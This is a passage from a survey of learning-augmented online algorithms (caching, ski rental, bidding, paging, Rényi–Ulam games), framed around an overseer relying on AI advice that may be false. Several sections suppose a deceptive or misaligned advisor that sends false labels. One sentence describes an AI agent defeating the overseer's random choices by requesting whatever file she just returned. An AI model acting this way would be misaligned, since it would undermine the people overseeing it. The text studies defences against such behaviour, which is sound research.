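She can do very badly with that rule even when the forecasts are nearly right. Suppose her desk holds two files and requests come in rounds: file A once, then B and C alternately, 50 times each. Whenever A comes up, the advisor forecasts that the very next request will be for A again. All its other forecasts are correct. The reviewer keeps A throughout the round, because no other file has an earlier forecast, so she fetches B and C 50 times each when two fetches per round would have been enough. Yet only one forecast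 in 101 is wrong, and the average error is less than one place. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii use a similar example to show that the ratio of her fetches to the fewest possible can grow in proportion to the error. The obvious repair, returning any file whose forecast time has passed, also fails. If the advisor always forecasts three busy files slightly too early, the reviewer keeps returning those while an idle fourth file stays on the desk.

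Their own method, Predictive Marker, adapts an older randomized algorithm called Marker:

1. The reviewer works in phases and begins each phase with no marks on any file. She marks a file when a request for it arrives, and she may return only unmarked files. When she needs a new file and every file on the desk has a mark, she erases the marks and starts a new phase.
2. If she needs a file that was not on the desk when the phase began, she makes room by returning the unmarked file with the latest forecast. This return starts a chain.
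3. If she needs the returned file again in the same phase, the forecast misled her. She fetches it and returns another unmarked file, again the one with the latest forecast, and the chain grows by one.
4. Once a chain is longer than $H_k$ (the harmonic number, about 5.2 for 100 files), she ignores the forecasts for that chain and returns unmarked files at random.

In the example with files A, B and C, she now makes three fetches per round instead of 100. She still returns B by mistake once, but when she fetches B again, A is the only file without a mark, so she has to return A.

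A long chain is possible only if the forecasts were badly wrong. Each file in the chain had a later forecast than the file after it, yet the reviewer needed it sooner. To get $m$ files into exactly the reverse order, the advisor must be off by a total of at least $m^2/5$ places, so a chain of ten requires a summed error of at least 20. With $\mathrm{OPT}$ as the fewest possible fetches, this leads to a competitive ratio of at most

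$$2\cdot\min\left\{1+2\sqrt{5\,\eta/\mathrm{OPT}},\;\; 2H_k\right\}.$$

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii divide the error by $\mathrm{OPT}$ because otherwise joining two copies of the same sequence would double the error, even though the advisor had become no worse. For a desk of 100 files, the bound on the ratio is 2 with perfect forecasts and never more than about 20.7. This guarantee is modest, since a reviewer with no advisor can achieve 5.2 by randomizing. The bound is below 5.2 only while the summed error is less than about an eighth of a place per optimal fetch. Switching to random choices sooner lowers the cap but makes the ratio rise faster with the error.

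The cap also assumes that the requests don't depend on the reviewer's random choices. An AI agent that both advises her and generates the work could break this assumption by noticing which file she has returned and requesting it next. Then only the marks would protect her, by limiting the ratio to $k$, or 100 here.

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii tested the algorithms on check-ins from a social network and trips from a bicycle-hire scheme, using forecasts from a published model that they did not tune for the purpose. Following the forecasts blindly took more than twice the optimal number of fetches on both data sets. Returning the least recently used file, which needs no forecasts, took 1.280 and 1.859 times the optimal number, and Predictive Marker took 1.266 and 1.810 times. They set Predictive Marker's switching point so high that it never made random choices. It improved only slightly on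 the standard rule, but the same forecasts did serious harm when the algorithm followed them blindly.

*Near-Optimal Bounds for Online Caching with Machine Learned Advice* (2019) later improved the dependence on the prediction error and proved a lower bound. *Better and Simpler Learning-Augmented Online Caching* (Wei, 2020) offered a simpler approach. More recently, Zhao and colleagues described Guard, a method that adds protection to certain rules that follow predictions. It achieves the optimum when the forecasts are perfect and a ratio of at most $2H_{k-1}+2$ otherwise, which is about 12.4 for 100 files. Predictive Marker's guarantees in the same two cases are weaker, at 2 and 20.7.

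### Ski rental with a predicted number of days

Suppose that, in the oversight version of ski rental, a full audit costs as much as $B$ days of manual review, and an advisor predicts that the firm will keep its AI system in service for $y$ days. A firm that trusts this prediction would audit on the first day if $y\ge B$ and never otherwise. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; revised from a 2018 conference paper) shows that this rule costs at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the prediction's error in days. The rule is perfectly consistent and smooth, but no more robust than obeying an advisor that falsely says "never audit".

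Their remedy is to follow the prediction less strictly. The firm chooses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where a smaller $\lambda$ means more trust in the prediction. If $y\ge B$, the firm audits at the start of day $\lambda B$. Otherwise, it audits at the start of day $B/\lambda$. Both values are rounded up.

If the advisor correctly predicts a long service, the firm pays just under $\lambda B$ for reviews and $B$ for the audit, where $B$ would have been enough, so the ratio is at most $1+\lambda$. If it correctly predicts a short service, the firm never reaches the audit and pays the optimum. A false prediction of long service does most harm when the service ends on the day of the audit. The firm has then paid about $\lambda B+B$ against an optimum of $\lambda B$, a ratio of $1+1/\lambda$. After a false prediction of short service, the firm pays at most about $B/\lambda+B$ against an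 optimum of $B$, which is the same ratio. For an audit that costs 100 units:

| $\lambda$ | Audit day if the prediction is long | Audit day if it is short | Worst ratio, correct prediction | Worst ratio, any prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.09 | 10.99 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 400 | 1.24 | 4.99 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 125 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| 1 (no trust) | 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

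Kumar and colleagues also bound the ratio in terms of the error:

$$\min\left\{1+\frac1\lambda,\;\; 1+\lambda+\frac{\eta}{(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OPT}}\right\}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, this guarantee is better than the one a firm gets by ignoring the prediction, but only if the error is less than about a quarter of the optimal cost. The bound is often loose. If the advisor predicts 130 days and the service lasts 90, the bound is about 2.4, but the firm pays 149 units when the optimal cost is 90, a ratio of 1.66.

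A firm can do better on average by picking the audit day at random, with odds that depend on the prediction. For a robustness of 3, the randomized rule has a consistency of about 1.22 when $B$ is large, compared with 1.5 for the fixed rule.

### Why the two guarantees conflict

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, prove that for large $B$ no fixed rule can improve on these pairs of guarantees. They compare two inputs with the same prediction. Suppose an audit costs 100 units, the advisor predicts 1,000 days of service, and the firm requires a ratio of at most 1.1 if the prediction is right.

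If the service does last 1,000 days, the optimum is 100 units, so the firm may spend no more than 110. It therefore has to audit on day 11 at the latest. But the service might end on the very day of the audit. Up to that moment the firm has seen exactly what it would have seen in a service of 1,000 days, so it acts in the same way. With an audit on day 11 it pays 110 units where 11 would have been enough, a ratio of 10, and an earlier audit makes the ratio worse. In general, a consistency of $1+\lambda$ forces an audit by day $\lambda B+1$, and the robustness is then at least

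$$1+\frac{B-1}{\lambda B+1},$$

which approaches $1+1/\lambda$ as $B$ grows. The advisor's information cannot remove this conflict, because the firm has to commit itself before anything distinguishes the two services.

How much this matters depends on how much harm one wrong commitment can do. Wei and Zhang also study an overseer who must work through two cases of unknown length, can switch between them at will, and wants to minimize the sum of their completion times. The best possible guarantees pair a consistency of $1+\lambda$ with a robustness of $1+1/(1+6\lambda)$, for $\lambda$ up to one third. Even with complete trust ($\lambda=0$), her total is at most twice the optimum, since taking two cases in the wrong order can't more than double it. With $n$ cases, complete trust can make the total $n$ times the optimum. Consistency and robustness also conflict only mildly in caching, as Guard's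 guarantees show.

### Rules tuned to the prediction received

Wei and Zhang's result concerns the worst prediction the firm might receive. Li, Christianson and Li (2025) found in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that the firm can often do better for a particular prediction. When the advisor predicts a service shorter than $B$ days, waiting until day $B/\lambda$ to audit gains nothing. Scheduling the audit for day $B$ adds no cost if the prediction is right, and it keeps the worst ratio just under 2.

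When the prediction is only a little longer than $B$, the firm following their rule waits until the day after the predicted end to buy the audit. If the prediction is correct, the firm never buys the audit and pays $y$ units, while the optimum is $B$. For longer predictions, their rule is the same as the earlier one. The table compares the two rules for $B=100$ and $\lambda=0.5$, giving the ratio for a correct prediction first and the worst ratio second.

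| Predicted days | Kumar and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | audit on day 200: 1 and 2.99 | audit on day 100: 1 and 1.99 |
| 120 | audit on day 50: 1.49 and 2.98 | audit on day 121: 1.2 and 2.2 |
| 300 | audit on day 50: 1.49 and 2.98 | audit on day 50: 1.49 and 2.98 |

Li and colleagues prove that for large $B$ no other fixed rule can improve one of their guarantees for any given prediction without worsening the other. But under the rule in the middle row, a slightly wrong prediction can be expensive. If the advisor predicts 120 days and the service lasts 121, the firm buys an audit on the last day and pays 220 units, which is the worst-case ratio of 2.2. The older rule would have cost 149. In their simulations the new rule had a lower average ratio than the older one, but the wrong predictions there had a standard deviation of 500 days, so the results are weak evidence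 about near misses.

Researchers call this sudden loss of performance brittleness. It is easiest to see in one-max search, where a seller receives offers one at a time, may accept only one, and cannot go back to an offer she has refused. Suppose all offers lie between 1 and 100 units and the advisor predicts a best offer of 60. A seller who trusts this completely holds out for 60. If the best offer is 59.9, she refuses it and may end up with 1. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) describes how the performance of a well-known rule for this problem falls to its robustness guarantee even when the prediction error is arbitrarily small. That rule is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other rule can improve on its consistency or its robustness without doing worse on the other.

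For some problems, every Pareto-optimal rule is brittle, and *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof of this for one of them. For other problems, *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points to a family of Pareto-optimal rules that respond differently to small errors, so an overseer can't choose among these rules using the two standard guarantees alone.

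Li and colleagues' own answer is to require good performance for every error up to a chosen tolerance. In one-max search, the seller holds out for slightly less than the forecast. For offers between 1 and 100, no fixed rule can bring the product of consistency and robustness below 100, and their tolerant rule achieves that product for all errors within the tolerance. However, the seller can no longer choose the rules that trust the forecast most. With a tolerance of 0.5 units, her best guarantee for a nearly correct forecast is a ratio of 2, with a robustness of 50. This seems a small loss when nobody expects forecasts to be exact.

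### What the framework needs, and what it leaves out

All of these rules depend on a fallback with a known guarantee, such as Marker or the fixed audit on day $B$. Tossing a coin once to choose between the advisor and the fallback isn't robust, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because even a 1 per cent chance of an unlimited loss makes the average loss unlimited. For caching, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii suggest simulating both methods and switching whenever the one being followed has twice as many cache misses as the other. The total number of misses is then at most nine times that of the better method.

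*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) considers, for example, a customer who must buy a fixed amount of electricity by a deadline and also pays a charge on her largest single purchase. If she always buys a weighted average of what the advisor and the fallback recommend, one huge recommended purchase can leave her with a fixed share of the resulting peak charge, and her worst ratio grows in proportion to the number of trading periods. The paper's method follows the advice only while the accumulated cost of doing so stays within a budget, and it achieves the best possible trade-off up to a constant factor.

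The approvals example shows how little a cautious mixture can sometimes achieve. The overseer with 1,000 proposed changes, 20 of them harmful, can block everything and lose 980 units. Suppose instead that she approves, without inspection, at most $m$ of the changes the advisor labels safe and blocks the rest. If the labels are right, she loses $980-m$. If they are wrong, she may lose $980+100m$ for $m$ up to 20, when all the harmful changes get through and the loss reaches 2,980. To keep her worst loss within 50 per cent of the 980 units she would lose by blocking everything, she can approve only four changes, which saves her 4 units at best. Approvals beyond the twentieth don't raise the worst loss, so an overseer who approves 20 or more, but not all, of the changes labelled safe takes on the whole risk for a fraction of the benefit. The firm in ski rental can hedge with little loss because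 its review costs build up a day at a time.

Another difficulty is that a smoothness bound is informative only if a larger error tends to mean more harm, which is often not true of the usual error measures. If the advisor predicts 1,000 days of service and the system lasts 150, the error is 850 days, and with $\lambda=0.5$ and $B=100$ the error-dependent term is 18.5. But the firm does what it would have done with a correct prediction, and its ratio is 1.49. In caching, only the order of the forecasts affects which file the reviewer returns, so an advisor whose forecasts are all ten places late has a large summed error but does no damage.

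Counting wrong labels among the approvals fails in the same way, as the example of the deceptive advisor showed. The overseer could instead weight each wrong label by the loss it causes. The error would then equal the harm, so a bound based on it would not help her judge the advice beforehand. She also usually can't observe the error in time. As Zhao and colleagues note, she has to fix $\lambda$ before she knows how wrong the prediction is, and adjusting her trust as evidence comes in requires a separate analysis.

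The problem is worse for advice in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues find no standard measure of error for free-form text. Someone has to turn a language model's explanation or recommendation into a defined quantity, such as a number of days, and then prove a guarantee for the resulting rule. The rule can still be robust if it limits the loss for every value of that quantity, but consistency and smoothness are undefined until someone specifies what a correct message would be.

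The three guarantees also leave out how much information the advisor has to send. For 1,000 requests, each forecast of the next request takes about 10 bits, or 10,000 bits in all, whereas an honest oracle needs only one bit per request to make the reviewer's decisions optimal. Zhao and colleagues observe that a full set of forecasts may contain far more information than the advice counted in complexity results. Some recent work on caching limits the advisor to one bit per request, which may be wrong.

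## Counting bits when some may be false

The untrusted-advice model of Angelopoulos and colleagues counts the advisor's bits and also allows for false ones. The advisor sends a string of bits $\phi$ about the input $\sigma$, and a decision rule $A$ that reads the string has a cost of $A(\sigma,\phi)$. The rule gets two scores:

$$r_A=\sup_\sigma\,\inf_\phi\,\frac{A(\sigma,\phi)}{\mathrm{OPT}(\sigma)},\qquad w_A=\sup_\sigma\,\sup_\phi\,\frac{A(\sigma,\phi)}{\mathrm{OPT}(\sigma)}.$$

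The trusted ratio $r_A$ applies when the advice is correct and corresponds to consistency. The untrusted ratio $w_A$ applies when an adversary writes the advice and corresponds to robustness. In ski rental with one bit of advice, always following the bit gives $(r_A, w_A) = (1, \infty)$, and ignoring it gives just under $(2, 2)$.

Once the advice bits are fixed, a deterministic rule behaves like an ordinary rule without an advisor. An advisor who sends $b$ bits therefore chooses one of $2^b$ such rules, which the overseer has drawn up beforehand. An honest advisor picks the best rule for the input, while a hostile one picks the worst. The untrusted ratio is therefore the ratio of the worst rule in the set, and if the overseer adds a rule for an honest advisor to use, a hostile one can choose it too.

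### One bit in ski rental

Suppose again that a full audit of an AI system costs as much as $B$ days of manual review. The firm receives one bit indicating whether the service will last at least $B$ days. If the bit means "long", the firm audits on day $k$, where $k$ is at most $B$. If it means "short", the firm audits on day $B$ if the system is still running.

After a correct "long", the firm pays $k-1+B$ against an optimum of $B$. After a false "long", the worst that can happen is that the service ends on day $k$, when $k$ units would have been enough. A correct "short" leads to the optimum, and a false one to the usual ratio of $2-1/B$. The rule's two scores are therefore

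$$\left(1+\frac{k-1}{B},\;\;1+\frac{B-1}{k}\right).$$

For an audit that costs 100 units:

| Audit day after "long" | Trusted ratio | Untrusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 5.95 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can improve on these pairs, however long the advice. Like Wei and Zhang, they compare two services that look the same until the audit, but their proof holds for every $B$ and for any message. If a rule's trusted ratio is at most $1+(k-1)/B$, with $k$ below $B$, and the service lasts $B+k$ days, the firm may spend at most $B+k-1$ when the advice is honest. Reviewing by hand to the end would cost more than that, so the firm must audit on some day $j$ no later than $k$.

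If a dishonest advisor sends the same message and the service ends on day $j$, the ratio is $1+(B-1)/j$, which is at least $1+(B-1)/k$. The message's length makes no difference, because the dishonest advisor can copy a message of any length.

A longer message can still be useful in particular cases. Under the rule of Li and colleagues, for example, a forecast of 120 days allows better guarantees than the word "long" alone. But the theorem concerns the worst message the firm might receive, and the extra detail doesn't help with that message.

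### Online bidding: more bits do help

In online bidding, a player makes increasing bids until one is at least an unknown number $u\ge1$, and pays the sum of all the bids. Suppose an overseer has to run a test on an AI system without knowing how many hours the test will need. If the test doesn't finish within the time limit she sets, it yields nothing and she has to start again with a longer limit.

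Without advice, she should double the limit each time. The successful limit is less than $2u$, and the limits add up to less than twice the last one, so the total is below $4u$. No deterministic rule guarantees a factor smaller than 4. If the test needs 65 hours and she starts with a limit of 1 hour, she spends 255 hours, 3.9 times the optimum.

One bit of advice lets her choose between two doubling sequences of limits, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or the same numbers multiplied by $\sqrt2$. An honest advisor names the sequence whose first limit to reach $u$ is closer to $u$. That limit is at most $\sqrt2\,u$, so the total is at most $2\sqrt2\,u$, or $2.83u$. For the 65-hour test, the second sequence succeeds with a limit of 90.5 hours and takes about 180 in all. If the bit is false, she still follows a doubling sequence, so her total is less than $4u$.

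With more bits she can choose among more sequences. For an untrusted ratio of 4, the trusted ratio with $b$ bits is $2^{1+1/2^b}$:

| Bits | Trusted ratio | Untrusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 4 |
| The exact value of $u$ | 2 | 4 |

*Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (Angelopoulos, Arsénio and Kamali, 2021) proves that these figures are the best possible for an equivalent scheduling problem. No finite number of bits reaches the last row, though three bits come within a tenth of it. An overseer who knows $u$ exactly and accepts a higher untrusted ratio $w$ can lower the trusted ratio further, to $\tfrac12\left(w-\sqrt{w^2-4w}\right)$, which is 1.38 for $w=5$ and 1.27 for $w=6$.

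The two problems differ in how many rules the overseer can safely put on the menu. In ski rental, the audit on day $B$ is the only fixed rule that achieves the best ratio available without advice, so adding a second rule to the menu makes the untrusted ratio worse. In bidding, every doubling sequence is equally good in the worst case, so the overseer can let the advisor choose among all of them and, even if it lies, do no worse than with no advisor.

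### Bin packing: a small gain at a high price

In bin packing, items of size at most 1 arrive one by one, and the decider must put each into a bin of capacity 1, using as few bins as possible. At the time of Angelopoulos and colleagues' paper, the best known rule without advice used at most about 1.578 times the optimal number of bins on long inputs, and no such rule could get below about 1.543.

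An older method reaches a ratio of 1.5 by asking the advisor how many "critical" items will arrive, meaning those between one half and two thirds of a bin in size. It opens that many bins at once, reserves two thirds of each for a critical item, and puts tiny items only in the remaining third. If the advisor exaggerates and no critical items arrive, the reserved space stays empty. Two tiny items slightly larger than one sixth of a bin don't fit in the remaining third, so each bin gets only one. Each bin is then little more than one-sixth full, which makes the untrusted ratio 6.

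Angelopoulos and colleagues limit the damage by capping the proportion of bins with reserved space, whatever the advisor reports. For a trusted ratio $r$ of at least 1.5, the untrusted ratio of their method is

$$\max\{33-18r,\;7/4\}.$$

Raising the trusted ratio from 1.5 to 1.55 thus lowers the untrusted one from 6 to 5.1. That is a good trade for someone already committed to using the advice, but the method compares less well with using no advice. Once $r$ exceeds 1.578, the rule without an advisor is better on both ratios, and at that point the method's untrusted ratio is still about 4.6. The decider therefore gains at most 5 per cent when the advice is right, and risks a bound at least about three times worse when it is wrong.

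In the list-update problem, where the decider keeps frequently requested items near the front of a list, false advice does much less harm. Two true bits select one of three standard rules and lower the ratio from 2 to 5/3. If the bits are false, the ratio is at most 5/2, because none of the three rules has a higher ratio.

### Coin flips that the advisor cannot corrupt

Untrusted advice cannot always stand in for a coin flip, as an honest oracle's advice can, because the overseer can trust her own coin.

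In the time-limit example, suppose she flips a coin to choose between the two doubling sequences. In the worst case, the test needs slightly more time than one of the limits. One sequence then takes $4u$ and the other $2.83u$, an average of $3.41u$. Following the advice bit takes $2.83u$ in the worst case if the bit is true and $4u$ if it is false, so the coin is worse than a true bit and better than a false one.

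Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that already have plenty of advice. If $u$ has a known but very large upper limit, a deterministic rule can come close to a trusted ratio of 2 and an untrusted ratio of 4. Adding one coin flip makes both ratios about 3, and no amount of advice would bring a deterministic rule's untrusted ratio that low. Randomization helps even more in ski rental. For large $B$ and an untrusted ratio of 6, a randomized rule with one advice bit has a trusted ratio of 1.09, while deterministic rules with unlimited advice cannot get below 1.2. The ratios for randomized rules are averages over the coin flips.

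### When the advisor can lie only a few times

The untrusted ratio allows every bit to be false. Often the overseer has reason to believe that most answers are true but cannot tell which. Suppose she asks $q$ yes-or-no questions and knows that at most $h$ of the answers are false. Mathematicians call this a Rényi–Ulam game. One player secretly picks one of $m$ options, and the other must identify it by asking questions. The first player may lie up to $h$ times.

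A counting argument gives the minimum number of questions. For each option, the responder can choose where to lie, and so can produce

$$S(q,h)=\sum_{j=0}^{h}\binom{q}{j}$$

different sequences of answers. To be certain of the option, the questioner needs every possible sequence to point to one option only. There are $2^q$ sequences in all, so $m\cdot S(q,h)$ can be at most $2^q$. With 16 options and one possible lie, seven questions are the minimum, since $16\times(1+7)=2^7$. Conversely, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2023), in *Rényi-Ulam Games and Online Computation with Imperfect Advice*, use a known strategy that succeeds whenever $m\cdot S(q-h,h)$ is at most $2^{q-h}$. It needs only questions of the form "is it number $a$ or lower?". Together the two bounds give:

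| Possible lies | Questions for 16 options | Questions for a million options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 7 to 8 | 25 to 26 |
| 2 | 10 to 12 | 29 to 31 |
| 3 | 13 to 16 | 33 to 36 |

The right-hand column applies to the overseer who searches a million versions of a program for the one that introduced a fault, if she asks an advisor instead of running tests. Each possible lie costs her four to six more questions. Asking every question three times and taking the majority would also protect her against one lie, but it would take 60 questions. In the approvals example, an honest advisor could identify the 20 harmful changes among 1,000 with 138 answers. If one answer may be false, 146 or 147 are enough, and if five may be, between 168 and 173. (She would have to ask all the questions before her first decision, and the advisor would have to know every change in advance.)

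If the number of lies grows with the number of questions, each answer loses value. When a tenth of the answers may be false, the bounds imply that each answer in a long series is worth between about 0.45 and 0.53 of a true one. The strategy's guarantee disappears when a third of the answers may be false.

Angelopoulos and Kamali apply the game to several online problems, among them that of the seller who may accept only one offer. With offers between 1 and 100 units and no advice, her best guaranteed ratio is 10. With advice, she draws up a list of threshold prices, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and uses her questions to find the highest threshold that the best offer will reach. She then accepts the first offer at or above it. With eight questions:

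| Possible false answers | Guaranteed ratio | Lower limit for any fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.16 |

Eight answers, one of which may be false, help the overseer as much as four true ones. If three of the eight may be false, this method is no better than having no advisor, but the gap between the last two columns means a better method may exist.

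The guarantee fails if the advisor exceeds the cap. A seller who allows for one false answer and receives two may hold out for 76 units when the best offer is slightly lower, and end up with only 1 unit. Angelopoulos and Kamali also show how to add a fallback guarantee for this case, but it somewhat reduces performance when the advisor stays within the cap.

How reasonable a cap is depends on the kind of error. If the advisor errs at random in 5 per cent of its answers, a set of eight will include more than one false answer about 6 per cent of the time. A deceptive advisor has no reason to keep its false answers within any cap. A cap is more reasonable if the answers come from separate systems and the overseer has grounds to think only a few of those systems are compromised. Zhao and colleagues describe a related model in which each prediction is correct with at least a known probability,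 independently of the others, and may otherwise be anything.

### Paging with one doubtful bit per request

In the paging problem, a reviewer's desk holds $k$ files, and she must fetch any requested file that isn't on it. She makes the fewest possible fetches if an honest oracle gives her one bit per request, marking the requested file "keep" or "drop". Far fewer bits would help her little, even if all of them were true. *Paging with Succinct Predictions* (Antoniadis, Boyar and colleagues, 2022) studies how well she can do with one bit per request when some of the bits are false.

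Their deterministic method is simple. When the reviewer needs space, she returns a file marked "drop". If there is none, she clears the whole desk and starts again. The number of fetches is at most

$$\mathrm{OPT}+(k-1)\cdot(\text{false keeps})+(\text{false drops}),$$

plus a constant. The two errors have such different weights because a file she wrongly returns costs her one fetch when she needs it again. A file she wrongly keeps takes up space while she returns other files that she will soon need.

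No deterministic method can have a smaller weight on either error and still be optimal when the bits are right. The reviewer can reduce the weight on false keeps to $2H_k$ by choosing at random among the files marked "keep" when she has to return one. For a desk of 100 files, this reduces the weight from 99 to about 10.4. If 1,000 fetches are unavoidable and the advisor makes 20 false keeps and 50 false drops, the bound falls from 3,030 fetches to about 1,260.

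The method is smooth, but these bounds grow without limit as the errors increase. Antoniadis and colleagues point out that the reviewer can cap the ratio by combining the method with a randomized one that ignores the advisor. With 100 files, she can keep her ratio to the optimum at or below 1.1 when the bits are right and about 5.7 when they are wrong, apart from a fixed additive term. Predictive Marker guarantees only 2 and 20.7, although it receives a full forecast with every request.

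She could instead have each bit predict whether she will need the current file in the next phase of the Marker algorithm. A false prediction that she will need it then adds at most $H_k$ fetches, about half as many as a false keep adds, but her guaranteed ratio with correct bits rises from 1 to 2.

Classifiers that produce such bits already exist. Antoniadis and colleagues cite Hawkeye, which labels data as worth keeping in a computer's cache or not. Hawkeye won a competition for cache-management methods.

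### Asking the advisor less often

Even one bit per request may be too much if a large model takes a long time to compute each prediction. In *Algorithms for Caching and MTS with reduced number of predictions*, Abdel Sadek and Eliáš (2024) let the reviewer decide when to ask. Each time, she asks the advisor to name files on her desk that the optimal plan would not have there.

If the advisor is right, two queries per unavoidable fetch are enough for an optimal result, however many requests there are. If a million requests require only 1,000 fetches, she needs at most 2,000 queries. With half a query per unavoidable fetch, no method can guarantee a ratio better than the order of $\log k$, which she could achieve with coin flips alone. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) shows that she needs to follow the advice only when a request arrives for a file that no optimal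 plan for the requests so far would have on the desk.

Further queries protect her against errors. Let $x$ be the prediction error per unavoidable fetch. Up to constant factors, Abdel Sadek and Eliáš obtain:

| Queries per unavoidable fetch | Growth of the ratio with the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | $kx$ |
| order of $\log k$ | $x$ |
| order of $\log^2 k$ | $\sqrt x$ |
| order of $\sqrt k$ | $\log x$ |

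The last row matches the best earlier method that queries the advisor at every request. The number of queries is also provably close to the minimum for each rate of growth. As in the game with lies, the reviewer needs few answers if all are true, and must ask for more to protect against false ones.

Caching is a favourable case. Abdel Sadek and Eliáš also consider a broad class of problems in which the decider moves between states and is penalised for moving and for being in a bad state. If she can query the advisor only once every $a$ steps, the guaranteed ratio grows in proportion to $a$ even when the advice is right, and no method avoids this for the class as a whole.

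If each query has a price, the firm must decide when to ask. Suppose the firm in ski rental must pay 10 units for a correct bit, and an audit costs 100. If it asks on the first day and the service ends that evening, it has paid 11 units instead of 1. It does better to review by hand for 27 days and ask on day 28. If the answer is "short", the worst case is that the service ends that day and the firm has paid 38 units instead of 28. If the answer is "long", the firm audits at once and pays 137 instead of 100. It never pays more than 1.37 times the minimum, compared with 1.99 times without the bit. Drygala and co-authors studied ski rental with predictions that each have a fixed cost in 2023, but Zhao and colleagues still list the cost of predictions among the field's open problems.

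### Are problems that need many bits also hard with predictions?

Berg, Boyar and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity Classes for Online Problems with and without Predictions*, classify problems in which each decision comes with one predicted bit. They start from asymmetric string guessing, where each change the overseer blocks costs 1 unit, but a harmful change she approves now costs $t$ units instead of being fatal. If she follows the advisor's labels, her cost is exactly

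$$\mathrm{OPT}+(t-1)\cdot(\text{harmful changes labelled safe})+(\text{good changes labelled harmful}).$$

With 20 harmful changes, $t=100$ and an advisor with a blind spot that passes 12 of them, this comes to $20+99\times12=1{,}208$ units.

Berg and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule has a better guarantee of this form, except the rule of ignoring the labels and approving everything, which has a ratio of $t$. Suppose the advisor labels every change safe, and an adversary makes a change harmful exactly when she approves it. Each approval then adds 100 units to her loss and 1 to the optimum's, and each block adds 1 to hers and nothing to the optimum's. Choosing which labels to believe doesn't help her, because the adversary makes every decision wrong.

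A problem is hard in this classification if a good method for it would yield an equally good method for string guessing, and complete if the reverse is also true. Choosing points in a network so that every link has a chosen endpoint is complete when no point has more than $t$ links. Deciding which overlapping bookings to turn down is also complete when no booking overlaps more than $t$ others, although this is easy for anyone who sees all the bookings in advance. *Comparing the Hardness of Online Minimization and Maximization Problems with Predictions* (2024) extends the classification to problems in which the decider maximizes a gain.

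The new classification partly agrees with advice complexity. The network problem with no limit on the number of links is also among the hardest when the overseer counts correct bits. Paging, where the requests reveal a good deal, is not complete in the new classification. But Berg and colleagues stress that results do not carry over between the two theories, because advice complexity measures the quantity of information and their classes measure its quality.

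The difference between correct and possibly false advice is greatest when a single wrong approval is catastrophic. With correct advice, about 322 bits per thousand changes are enough to keep the number of blocked changes within twice the number of harmful ones. When the labels may be false, no deterministic rule has a finite guarantee of the form above. If every label is "safe", approving even one change may be catastrophic, and blocking them all loses 1,000 units even though none may be harmful.

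These results assume that the overseer learns nothing from the changes themselves and doesn't know how many are harmful. If she knows that 20 are harmful, she loses 1,000 units by blocking everything, less than she would lose by following the advisor with the blind spot. For problems that are hard in this sense, Berg and colleagues conclude that one predicted bit per decision is probably too little, and that the decider needs richer predictions or a more accurate measure of their error.

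## Acting on advice when the advisor may be misaligned

A robust rule protects the overseer against the worst possible message, but it limits how much she can rely on the advisor, even when she thinks the advisor is probably honest. In the approvals example, a cautious overseer could approve only four of the 1,000 changes on the advisor's word.

Dworczak and Smolin let the overseer take into account how likely she thinks the advisor is to be truthful. In their model, the advisor tells the truth with a known probability $\alpha$, the alignment probability, and otherwise may send any message. If she puts $\alpha$ at 0.9 and follows every label, she loses nothing when the advisor is truthful and at most 2,980 units when it isn't. Her expected loss is therefore at most 298 units, less than a third of the 980 she loses by blocking everything.

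### The model and its objective

The state $\omega$ is one of $N$ possibilities. From its evidence, the advisor forms a belief that assigns a probability to each state, such as an 80 per cent chance that the patient is sick. Given the state, this evidence is independent of any private evidence the overseer has. An aligned advisor reports its belief, while a misaligned advisor with the same evidence may report anything, including the truth.

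A decision rule $\sigma$ fixes the overseer's action for every combination of report and private evidence. Its score is

$$V(\sigma)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}\mid\text{truthful reports}]+(1-\alpha)\,\inf_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}\mid\text{reporting strategy }\beta],$$

where $\beta$ ranges over everything a misaligned advisor might do. The overseer picks the rule with the highest score. The two terms play the same part as the trusted and untrusted ratios, but they are expected payoffs, and $\alpha$ says how much each one counts.

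The probability that an advisor is aligned is different from how often its advice is correct. An aligned advisor with poor evidence is often wrong, and a misaligned one may be right about everything except the few cases that matter.

### Three cases by hand

Suppose two states are equally likely, the advisor knows which is true, and the overseer has no evidence of her own. She scores 1 for choosing the right state and 0 for choosing the wrong one. If she follows the advice, an aligned advisor always leads her to the right choice and a misaligned one can always lead her to the wrong one, so her guaranteed expected score is $\alpha$, the probability that the advisor is aligned. If she ignores the advice, it is 0.5. She can't beat both options by following the advice only some of the time. If she follows it with probability $p \geq 0.5$ and does the opposite otherwise, her guaranteed expected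 score is $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)(1-p)$, which changes linearly from 0.5 to $\alpha$ as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1. She should therefore follow the advice if $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

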